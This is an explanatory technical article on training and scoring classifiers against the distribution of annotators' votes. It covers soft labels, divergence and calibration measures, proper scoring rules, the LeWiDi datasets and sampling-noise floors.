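# Training and Scoring Classifiers Against Human Label Distributions: Soft Labels, Bayesian Methods and Regression

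## How annotators' votes become a target for a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts items, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of categories. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which they collect examples, ask people called annotators to label them, and adjust the program until its answers fit the labels. Because any one annotator can make a mistake, a project often asks several to label each item, and on many tasks their answers differ. Standard practice keeps the answer with the most votes and discards the rest. This works when nearly everyone agrees on what a picture shows, but less well when the question is whether a comment is offensive. Some researchers now train and score classifiers on how the votes split. They aim for fidelity, meaning that the probabilities a classifier assigns to an item's labels should match the shares of people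 who would choose them.

### One item, two targets

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a comment that five annotators graded for the severity of its cyberbullying. Three chose "mild", one "moderate" and one "severe". These votes can yield two training targets. The majority label is "mild", stored as (1, 0, 0), which puts all the weight on that label. The soft label is the list of vote shares, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). More generally, a soft label is any target that spreads its weight over the labels as a probability distribution.

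A comment that all five annotators graded "mild" gets the same majority label as one that only three graded "mild". In the Instagram comments that Bisharat and colleagues study, all five annotators agreed on only 4.1 per cent of 9,553 comments, and about a quarter of the comments split three to one to one. Another 1,757 comments had no single most common grade, and the team left them out of its majority-label comparisons. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), who organised a competition on learning from disagreement, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, broke ties at random, so a two-two vote on whether a message was abusive became "abusive" or "not abusive" by chance.

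The human label distribution P is the share of a whole population of annotators who would give the item each label. Nobody observes P directly, and the soft label is only a rough estimate of it when there are five votes.

### From raw scores to a loss

A neural classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

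Q(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raw scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 for mild, moderate and severe give the predicted distribution Q = (0.74, 0.16, 0.10). Q depends only on the gaps between scores, and wider gaps make it sharper.

Three related quantities then compare Q with the votes. Entropy measures how divided a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(k) log P(k)

It is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the votes spread evenly. With natural logarithms, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. Cross-entropy brings in the prediction:

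H(P,Q) = −Σ P(k) log Q(k)

One way to read it is to draw a label at random from P and charge the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that label. Cross-entropy is the average charge, here 1.01. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of that charge which a better prediction could have avoided:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

For the example it comes to 0.06, and the three quantities fit together as

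H(P,Q) = H(P) + KL(P||Q)

H(P) depends only on the votes, so training cannot change it, and a model that lowers its cross-entropy against soft labels lowers its KL divergence by the same amount. Both reach their minimum when Q equals P. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer this pairing because the training objective then agrees with the evaluation measure. KL weights each label's penalty by P(k), so the loss can grow without limit when a model puts almost nothing on a label some annotators chose. Other distance measures behave differently here. Because cross-entropy includes H(P), its scores can mislead a reader who compares datasets. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.95 on this comment, but it would score zero on a unanimous one.

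Majority-label training uses the same loss with (1, 0, 0) in place of P. Only the majority label's term remains, so the loss is −log Q(mild), or 0.31 for the prediction above. If the model becomes more confident and predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), its majority-label loss falls to 0.11, but its soft-label loss rises from 1.01 to 1.26.

The two targets therefore move the same model's score for "mild" in opposite directions. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw scores as the prediction minus the target. For "mild" that is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 under the soft label, and since training moves against the gradient, the score goes down. Under the majority label it is 0.74 − 1 = −0.26, so the score goes up. It would keep going up, because no finite raw scores produce a probability of exactly 1.

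### Why majority labels overstate agreement

A classifier trained on majority labels still learns intermediate probabilities for some items, because similar items in the training data can have different majority labels. But these probabilities estimate how often a label wins the majority among similar items, rather than the share of annotators who would choose it.

Take a large group of yes-or-no items that look alike to the model, and suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes to each. Five annotators, drawn at random, vote on every item. The chance that yes wins is the chance of three or more yes votes out of five. For any odd number of votes m and a yes share p, the binomial formula gives it as

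Σ C(m,i) p^i (1−p)^(m−i), summed over i from (m+1)/2 to m

If 60 per cent of people would choose a label (p = 0.60), the majority of five votes (m = 5) matches that label with probability 0.68. The probability rises to 0.85 with 25 votes and 0.98 with about a hundred. A classifier is calibrated to a set of labels if, among the items to which it gives a probability of 0.68, 68 per cent carry the label. For items on which people split 60–40, a model perfectly calibrated to majority labels therefore gives a probability of 0.68 if the labels come from five votes and 0.98 if they come from a hundred. Both probabilities are overconfident relative to the vote share. Adding annotators increases the overconfidence, because the majority label identifies the most popular answer more reliably but carries less information about how popular it was.

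Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) built a theory on this binomial effect in *How many labelers do you have?* In the simplest version, annotators vote independently, and the chance of a yes is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the item's features. Training on every vote recovers the true weights, while training on majority labels gives weights that are in the right proportions but too large. When there are many annotators, the inflation factor grows roughly with the square root of their number. Cheng and colleagues also prove that an analyst who has only the majority labels, and knows neither the number of votes nor the curve that turns scores into vote probabilities, cannot recover the original weights.

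They tested the prediction on BlueBirds, a set of 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each. Models that used all the votes were more accurate and better calibrated to the annotators. The same held in a larger image set, CIFAR-10H, for 441 photographs on which annotators agreed at most 90 per cent of the time. The distortion arises on items that annotators disagree about, so the two kinds of training hardly differed on the whole of CIFAR-10H, where more than 80 per cent of the images had unanimous votes.

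In this theory, majority labels still have one advantage when the assumed curve is wrong. A model trained on every vote then stops gaining from extra annotators, while a model trained on majority labels keeps getting slowly better at picking the right answer. A developer who needs only the top label and has no good account of how annotators vote therefore has a reason to train on majority labels.

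### Where the disagreement comes from

Whether a classifier should reproduce a split among annotators depends on what caused the split. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, distinguishes three causes: error, where an annotator did not follow the instructions; ambiguity, where the instructions leave the answer open; and subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs.

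The 2023 competition contains a clear case of the last kind. For its HS-Brexit dataset, three Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three other people judged whether tweets were hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the Muslim annotators saw hate and the others did not, a pattern that random mistakes do not produce. Such a tweet is a three-three tie, so a coin toss decides its majority label. However, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Beyond Consensus*, that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences between annotators on less socially charged tasks such as word similarity.

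Carelessness is harder to identify. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Some of that is surely inattention, but a person who is torn may also answer differently on another day. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models what annotators believe the right label is separately from how reliably they express that belief. A vote share mixes both. The lone "severe" in the opening example could be a considered view or a misclick, and the five votes alone can't show which. Bisharat and colleagues attribute the disagreement in their corpus to the subjectivity of the task, since the annotators had a rubric with examples, but a rubric does more to rule out vague instructions than fatigue.

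Some evidence suggests that error accounts for the smaller part of annotators' disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples in two datasets of human preferences, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for the variation worth keeping, which is plausible variation in annotation rather than errors such as attention slips. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that competing views cannot all be right, when often two labels are. She objects that every stage assumes one true answer: the dataset records one label, training rewards the model for producing it, and evaluation counts only that label as correct. A model can then score well on accuracy while its probabilities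 look nothing like human judgment, and the evaluation would not reveal the mismatch. Dropping the contested items wastes data and can make the model worse.

Plank first asks dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels, if only for part of the data. If a dataset keeps only the majority label, nobody can recover the individual votes. She grants that a single answer makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, and that separating errors from real variation is still an open problem. Singh and colleagues go further and call the distribution of votes the correct target wherever annotators legitimately disagree. Applying that claim requires telling legitimate disagreement from mistakes, and the votes are not marked as one or the other.

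### The datasets

Most experiments on the subject reuse a small number of datasets that kept their individual votes.

| Dataset | Items | What annotators judged | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs | which of ten objects is shown | 47–63, average 51 |
| ChaosNLI | 4,645 short text problems | which inference is right | 100 |
| GoEmotions | 58,009 Reddit comments | 27 emotions, or neutral | 3 or 5 |
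| HS-Brexit (LeWiDi 2023) | 1,120 tweets | hate speech | 6 |
| ArMIS (LeWiDi 2023) | 943 Arabic tweets | misogyny and sexism | 3 |
| ConvAbuse (LeWiDi 2023) | 4,050 conversations with chatbots | abuse | 2–8 |
| MD-Agreement (LeWiDi 2023) | 10,753 tweets | offensiveness | 5 |
| CSC (LeWiDi 2025) | 7,036 remarks in context | sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 4–6 |
| MultiPICo (LeWiDi 2025) | 18,778 replies in nine languages | irony | 2–21, about 5 on average |
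| Par (LeWiDi 2025) | 500 pairs of questions | paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI (LeWiDi 2025) | 500 pairs of sentences | which inference is right | 1–6, from a pool of 4 people |

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) made CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 judgments on the test images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They chose this benchmark partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people less sure what they show. They justified collecting the judgments by arguing that the most common label is the ideal training target only if nobody would ever pick another.

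*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI. In most of its problems, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For that part, Nie and colleagues picked items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so it is far more contested than ordinary data. They collected a hundred new votes per item, which changed the majority label on 25 per cent of the items from one source and 32 per cent of those from the other. For one item, annotators judged whether it follows that a woman on a bench with headphones on is listening to music. Three of the first five said it did, but 93 of the next hundred said it was neither certain nor ruled out. Because disagreement could not be used to detect bad work here, the team tested annotators on easy items with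 known answers and blocked those who scored below 75 per cent.

In *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), annotators could tick several emotions for one comment, so the shares for an item need not add up to 1. Three people rated each comment, and two more joined when the first three had no emotion in common. The 2023 event belongs to a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which added rating scales and asked entrants to predict individual annotators' answers as well as vote shares.

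### What the main methods change

Soft-label training replaces the target (1, 0, 0) with the vote shares (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the network and loss can stay the same. Bayesian averaging changes the predictor by keeping many settings of the network's weights that fit the training data reasonably well and averaging their predicted distributions. It can be used with either target. Regression treats the labels as numbers, say 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, and outputs a quantity such as their mean, which is 1.6 for the opening example. Two votes for mild and three for moderate also average 1.6, so a regression model needs a further assumption to produce a distribution.

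## Measuring the distance between predicted and human label distributions

Suppose annotators split P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) between mild, moderate and severe for the comment, and a classifier predicts Q = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The classifier favors the most popular label but gives it too much probability. Researchers have at least eight ways to measure this error. Some are the same quantity under different names, and some give their best score to a prediction that differs from the human label distribution.

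### One prediction under each measure

The KL divergence is 0.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). "Mild" contributes −0.24 to this total, "moderate" 0.18 and "severe" 0.46. "Severe" contributes most because KL depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and the model gave that label only a tenth of its vote share. Reversing the order of the distributions changes the result, with KL(Q||P) equal to 0.25. Studies of annotator disagreement usually put the human distribution first.

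The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) treats the two distributions alike. It compares each of them with their midpoint M, here (0.75, 0.14, 0.11), and averages the results:

JSD(P,Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0.10 in the example. It can't become infinite, because M is above zero wherever P or Q is. Some papers instead report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so figures from two papers may not be comparable. The distance in the example is 0.32.

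The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute gaps between the two lists:

Σ |P(k) − Q(k)| = 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.60

Half of that, 0.30, is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to other labels to turn Q into P. The Brier score squares each gap before adding, which gives 0.137, and two thirds of that comes from the gap on "mild". Forecasters devised the Brier score for single outcomes such as rain or no rain. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls the version that compares a prediction with vote shares the "soft Brier score", and reports it alongside cross-entropy and Manhattan distance.

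Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, proposed a measure that looks more like ordinary accuracy. Soft accuracy adds up the part of each label's share that P and Q have in common:

Σ min(P(k), Q(k)) = 0.60 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.70

If a model predicts 70 per cent of the human distribution correctly, its soft accuracy is 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 is the total variation distance. Soft accuracy is therefore always 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance. On tasks where each annotator picks one label, all three measures rank any set of models in the same order from best to worst.

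Unlike these measures, the Wasserstein distance accounts for "severe" being further from "mild" than "moderate" is. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Turning Q into P means moving 0.12 from "mild" to "moderate", one step away, and 0.18 from "mild" to "severe", two steps away, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.48. If the model had predicted (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) instead, the other measures would stay the same, because annotators chose "moderate" and "severe" equally often. The Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.42, because less probability would have to move two steps.

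| Measure | Value for the example | Perfect score | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.40 | 0 | no limit |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score (sum of squares) | 0.137 | 0 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance (three ordered labels) | 0.48 | 0 | 2 |

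Entropy correlation is computed over a whole dataset instead of one item. An evaluator calculates the entropy of the votes and of the prediction for every item (0.950 and 0.375 in the example), then correlates the two lists. A high correlation means that the model is least certain on the items that annotators disagree about most. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) emphasizes this metric because it does not depend on the absolute size of the probabilities. This makes it suitable for selective prediction, in which a system answers only the items it is sure of.

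The same property makes it a poor measure of how closely predictions match human label distributions. A model gets a correlation of 1 if its entropies are all exactly half the human ones, or if its entropies equal the human ones but the probabilities are on the wrong labels. Kurniawan and colleagues tried training models directly on several evaluation measures but excluded this one because many different predictions reach its maximum.

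A model's predictions can move closer to human label distributions on average without the model learning which items people disagree about. In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) used one rule to flatten all of a model's predictions on ChaosNLI, the collection of text problems with a hundred votes each. This nearly halved the KL divergence but did not make the model more accurate. It also produced distributions that are rare among human annotators. When annotators disagree about a pair of sentences, they tend to split between "neither" and one of the other two labels, and seldom between "follows" and "contradicts". The smaller of the "follows" and "contradicts" probabilities averaged 0.03 in the human votes and 0.02 in the original predictions, but 0.06 after flattening.

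Entropy correlation and average distance can therefore rank models differently. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) considers this unsurprising, because entropy correlation measures how well a model identifies the items annotators disagree on, while Manhattan distance measures how far its predicted distribution is from their votes. The study reports several metrics for this reason.

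### Expected calibration error

Many papers on classifier confidence use none of the measures above. They report expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top label. In each bin, an evaluator compares the average top probability (confidence) with the share of predictions that match the majority label (accuracy). ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

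ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, start from the requirement that a model predicting the human label distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. ECE does not meet this requirement. The model's top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is below 1 on any item where people disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error.

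Suppose annotators split 60–20–20 on each of a hundred comments, with "mild" the most common label. If ECE is computed against the majority label, a model that predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for every comment has an ECE of 0.40, while an overconfident model that predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has an ECE of only 0.10. To reach zero, a model would have to give "mild" a probability of 1, even though 40% of annotators chose another label.

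Baan and colleagues proposed three replacements, all of which use the votes on each item:

- Entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. It is −0.575 for the running example, and the minus sign means that the model is more certain than the annotators.
- The ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do. This is stricter than accuracy, which looks only at the top label. Baan and colleagues leave open how to treat ties, such as the one between "moderate" and "severe" here.
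- Distribution calibration error (DistCE) is the total variation distance, so 0.30.

They tested these on the part of ChaosNLI that comes from SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs. The classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on SNLI. They also scored a version with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, and an "oracle" that returned the observed vote shares.

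| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, temperature-scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

ECE ranks the oracle last. It also makes temperature scaling appear to fix miscalibration almost completely, although the average distance to the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Because DistCE has a value for every item, Baan and colleagues could see that scaling removed some of the worst errors but also left fewer items on which the model matched the annotators almost exactly. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from being too certain to not being certain enough.

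The choice of temperature weakens the comparison a little. The experiment used the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items, so it shows the best that scaling can do for ECE, but a temperature fitted to the vote shares might have improved DistCE more. The oracle's ECE of 0.25 doesn't depend on this choice.

Kohli's results show how ECE could mislead a developer choosing between models. Kohli compared a model trained on ChaosNLI's majority labels with one trained on its vote shares (soft labels). The majority-label model had the better ECE, 0.036 against 0.098. But the soft-label model was closer to the annotators on KL divergence (0.136 against 0.226) and Brier score (0.079 against 0.118), and its entropy correlation was higher (0.643 against 0.487).

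Kohli also reports a corrected ECE, which compares the average prediction in each bin with the average vote share. This removes the penalty for uncertainty that reflects annotator disagreement, but errors within a bin can still cancel out. If 90 per cent of people say yes to one item and 30 per cent to another, a model that predicts 0.6 for both has an average error of zero, even though its DistCE is 0.30 on each. Standard ECE is still reasonable for a developer who wants to know how often the top label will match the majority. It is a poor measure of fidelity because it penalises a model for matching the human distribution whenever annotators disagree.

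### Why LeWiDi gave up cross-entropy

The 2023 edition of the LeWiDi competition scored predicted distributions by cross-entropy. For 2025 the organisers switched to Manhattan distance on the irony and inference datasets, and to Wasserstein distance on the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, which use rating scales. Leonardelli and colleagues base the change on Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who checked existing soft metrics against a list of properties that a good one should have. They found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively in several ways, and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit yes-or-no tasks better. They also warned that the metrics they examined do not reliably give fair comparisons when there are more than two labels.

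KL divergence also uses logarithms but, unlike cross-entropy, gives a perfect prediction a score of zero. Both measures lack an upper limit, which is harder to fix. Suppose the model moves almost all of the probability it gave "severe" to "moderate" and predicts (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001). The Manhattan distance stays at 0.60, while the KL divergence rises from 0.40 to 1.42. A few such items can determine a model's average score.

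If a fifth of all people really would call the comment severe, a model that gives that label almost no probability has made a serious mistake, and the large penalty is justified. But if the lone "severe" among five votes was a misclick, the model is penalized heavily for ignoring an error. A bounded measure caps the penalty, which helps when the votes aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

After the competition, Leonardelli and colleagues judged the new distances intuitive and robust. On every dataset, a score of zero means a perfect match. They note that the worst possible Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale. It is 5 for sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 and 10 for paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5, so Wasserstein scores can't be compared between datasets. They also say that how to evaluate ordered judgments needs more thought.

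### Manhattan distance and single votes

Manhattan distance, unlike cross-entropy, is not a proper scoring rule when the population's label distribution is estimated from a few votes. A scoring rule is proper if no prediction scores better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction scores worse on average.

Suppose that 70 per cent of people would say yes to an item, the dataset holds one vote for it, and the model predicts yes with probability q. If the vote is yes, the target is (1, 0) and the Manhattan distance is 2(1 − q). If the vote is no, the distance is 2q. The average over possible votes is

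0.7 × 2(1 − q) + 0.3 × 2q = 1.4 − 0.8q

This falls steadily as q rises. The best prediction is q = 1, that everyone will say yes. The corresponding average for the Brier score is

2(q − 0.7)² + 0.42

which is lowest at q = 0.7.

| Predicted probability of yes | Average Manhattan distance | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
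| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | infinite |

The log score is the penalty for a single vote, and cross-entropy is its average over the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through the same 0.7 case for the Brier and log scores, and *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) proves that both are proper for any number of labels. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the penalty for a forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen as 0.98 under the one-sided Brier score, which counts only the yes probability, and 4.6 under the log score.

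Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, explain why squares survive the switch from the true share p to a single vote and absolute values do not. The squared error expands to

(p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q²

The p² term is the same for every model, so it drops out when an evaluator compares two of them. What remains is linear in p, and a vote of 1 or 0 can replace p in a linear expression without changing its average. The difference between two models' Brier scores on raw votes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in their squared distance from the true shares, even with one vote per item. The absolute difference |p − q| has no such linear equivalent. (The level of the Brier score still includes a sampling-noise floor that no model can get below.)

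Extra votes gradually reduce the problem with Manhattan distance. For a yes-or-no item, the prediction with the lowest expected distance is the median of the distribution of observed vote shares. With five votes and a true share of 0.7, that median is 0.8. If the true share is above about 0.87, five votes are more likely than not to be a unanimous yes, so the best prediction is 1. With three votes, the same happens above about 0.79. With a hundred votes, the effect is negligible. Manhattan distance is thus fairly safe on ChaosNLI but risky on MultiPICo, the irony dataset to which LeWiDi applied it, where replies have about five votes each. The risk is greatest for items with a small dissenting minority.

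Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, which is right in the sense that only an exact match scores zero when the human distribution is known. Lai and colleagues' argument about absolute values shows that DistCE is no longer proper when votes are used in place of that distribution. This hardly affects the ChaosNLI results, which use a hundred votes per item, but DistCE will favour overconfidence on a dataset with three votes per item.

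Even with exact vote shares, the prediction with the lowest average absolute (Manhattan) distance can differ from the mean share. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) simulated many distributions for a two-label task and looked for the one fixed prediction with the lowest average distance to all of them. This was the mean of the distributions for the Brier score and KL divergence, but not for the Manhattan distance. The same happens when a classifier can't tell certain items apart. If three items look identical to it and their true yes shares are 1, 1 and 0.1, the single prediction with the lowest average Manhattan distance is 1, while the average share is 0.7.

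This matters more when developers train towards the metric. Leonardelli and colleagues report that in 2025 the team PromotionGo trained its irony classifiers on absolute error to match the competition's scoring, and tied for first place on the irony dataset. The result doesn't show how much of the score came from better estimates of disagreement and how much from predicting medians. A Brier score on the same submissions would help to separate the two.

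### A proper score for ordered labels

Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. On an ordered scale with equal steps, it equals the sum of absolute gaps between cumulative shares, which are the shares at or below each label. In the running example, the cumulative shares are 0.6 and 0.8 in the votes and 0.90 and 0.98 in the prediction, so the gaps of 0.30 and 0.18 add up to 0.48, as before. If the only vote comes from one annotator drawn from P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), predicting P itself gives an average Wasserstein distance of 0.80, which is worse than the 0.60 from predicting "mild" with certainty.

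The ranked probability score (RPS), which Epstein introduced in 1969, squares the gaps instead:

RPS(P,Q) = Σ (F_P(k) − F_Q(k))², summed over k from 1 to K − 1

F is the cumulative share and K is the number of labels. The example scores 0.30² + 0.18² = 0.122. With a single vote, predicting P now averages 0.40 and predicting "mild" with certainty averages 0.60, so the true distribution gets the better (lower) score. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the RPS as a Brier score on cumulative probabilities, so the RPS is strictly proper, like the Brier score. *Regression models for ordinal compositional data* (2026) uses the form given here to compare two whole distributions.

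Like Wasserstein distance, the RPS takes the order of the labels into account. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) points out that the RPS penalises probability far from the observed label more heavily than probability on a neighbouring one, whereas the log score depends only on the probability of the observed label. In the running example, swapping the model's probabilities for "moderate" and "severe" lowers the RPS from 0.122 to 0.104, and the Wasserstein distance also fell. Both measures assume that neighbouring labels are equally far apart, an assumption annotators may not share.

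*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports two criticisms of the RPS: its penalty for a confident wrong answer grows only in proportion to the distance from the right one, and it implicitly favors symmetric predictions. The review describes an alternative by Galdran that adds up the absolute gaps before squaring the total. This amounts to squaring each item's Wasserstein distance, and the resulting score is not proper when there are more than two labels. If people split 40–20–40 over three ordered labels and each item has one vote, predicting the middle label with certainty scores 0.40 on average under Galdran's formula, while predicting the true split scores 0.46, which is worse. The plain RPS is the safer choice for datasets with a handful of ratings per item.

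### Soft F1 and a test with lawyers

Some tasks let an annotator choose several labels at once, so the shares for an item can add up to more than 1. For these, Kurniawan and colleagues extended soft accuracy to a soft version of the F1 score. They took the idea from remote sensing, where one patch of a satellite image can be partly land and partly water. Soft micro F1 is twice the overlap divided by the total of all shares, human and predicted:

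2 Σ min(P, Q) / Σ (P + Q), summed over all items and labels

Suppose 80 per cent of annotators tick "anger" for a comment, 40 per cent tick "disgust" and nobody ticks "fear", while a model predicts 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The overlap is 0.8 and the shares total 2.2, so soft micro F1 is 0.73. When annotators pick exactly one label, the formula reduces to soft accuracy. A macro version averages the scores of the individual labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. All of these scores need the minimum of the two shares. Some remote-sensing work multiplies the shares instead, which would give a perfect prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) a score of only 0.44.

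Kurniawan and colleagues compared soft accuracy with 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better. They prove that soft accuracy never exceeds the Jensen–Shannon score. If annotators split 50–50 and a model predicts 20–80, soft accuracy is 0.70 and the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.93. They consider such a high score potentially misleading for a prediction that is clearly wrong. The high score is harder to interpret, but the bound doesn't imply that either measure ranks models better. On simulated distributions, the two measures correlated at 0.92 or more, while entropy correlation was nearly unrelated to either.

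To find out which measure best reflects expert opinion, they ran a study with 18 practising lawyers. The texts were descriptions of legal problems that members of the public had sent to Justice Connect, an Australian charity, and the task was to identify which of 33 areas of law applied to each. The predictions came from 13 training methods, each applied to RoBERTa and to the much larger LLaMA 3. A lawyer first read a text and marked the relevant areas, then saw the outputs of two methods and chose the more accurate one, or answered "both" or "neither". They used about 1,200 such choices on 445 texts to score every method, giving more weight to a win over a strong method than to a win over a weak one. They then correlated these scores with each measure's assessment of the same methods.

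| Metric | Correlation with lawyers' scores, RoBERTa | Correlation with lawyers' scores, LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Micro F1 on majority labels | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 on majority labels | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft micro F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score, and emphasizing soft micro F1 when readers need an interpretable number. The evidence for preferring these to ordinary F1 is weak. With RoBERTa, soft micro F1 had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the majority-label version, across only thirteen methods. The gap is wide with LLaMA 3, but none of the correlations for that model is statistically significant. The evidence against entropy correlation is stronger, since it was the only metric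 that did not reach significance with RoBERTa.

The study is also a limited test of fidelity because the lawyers were asked which output seemed more accurate to them, and they saw only the areas of law to which a method had given a probability above 0.1. A lawyer who is sure that a case concerns tenancy may prefer a model that predicts tenancy with equal confidence, even if a third of her colleagues would have marked it as a neighbourhood dispute. Kurniawan and colleagues also advise caution because the study covers only one dataset, on which annotators could choose several labels. A closer test of fidelity would be to ask the lawyers to predict how their colleagues had voted, or to check each metric's ranking against new votes on the same texts.

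## Estimating the human distribution from a few votes

Evaluators have to compare predictions with the soft label, which is only an estimate of the human label distribution P. They can use statistics to work out how far off that estimate is likely to be and whether a better one exists.

### The sampling-noise floor

Suppose n annotators, drawn at random from the population, vote on an item independently. The observed share of votes for label k, written S(k), then has an average of P(k) and a variance of P(k)(1 − P(k))/n. Adding the variances over all labels gives the expected squared error of the soft label:

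E[Σ (S(k) − P(k))²] = Σ P(k)(1 − P(k)) / n = (1 − Σ P(k)²) / n

For P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the squares add up to 0.44, so the expected error is 0.56/5 = 0.112 with five votes and 0.56/100 = 0.0056 with a hundred.

This is the sampling-noise floor for the Brier score. A model that predicts P exactly still averages 0.112 against five votes. The overconfident prediction (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has a squared distance of 0.137 from P, so it averages 0.249 against five votes and 0.142 against a hundred. Its average score is about twice that of a perfect model with five votes and about 25 times with a hundred.

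The floor drops out when an evaluator compares two models on the same items, but it distorts percentages, because halving the avoidable error lowers the total score by much less than half. It also makes scores from datasets with different numbers of votes hard to compare. An evaluator with at least two votes per item can estimate the floor as

(1 − Σ S(k)²) / (n − 1)

and subtract its average over the test set from the average Brier score. For the comment with three, one and one votes, the estimate is 0.56/4 = 0.14. The correction is too noisy to use on single items.

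Other measures have floors too, though no such simple formula for them. If 70 per cent of people find a reply ironic, a perfect model's prediction will differ from the observed vote shares by an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 with five votes and 0.07 with a hundred. The irony dataset MultiPICo has only a handful of votes per reply, so nobody should expect a score near zero on it.

Small samples also make people seem to agree more than they do. The entropy of P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.95, but the entropy of five votes drawn from it averages 0.71. A model that predicts P exactly would therefore seem too uncertain by 0.24 when judged by entropy calibration error.

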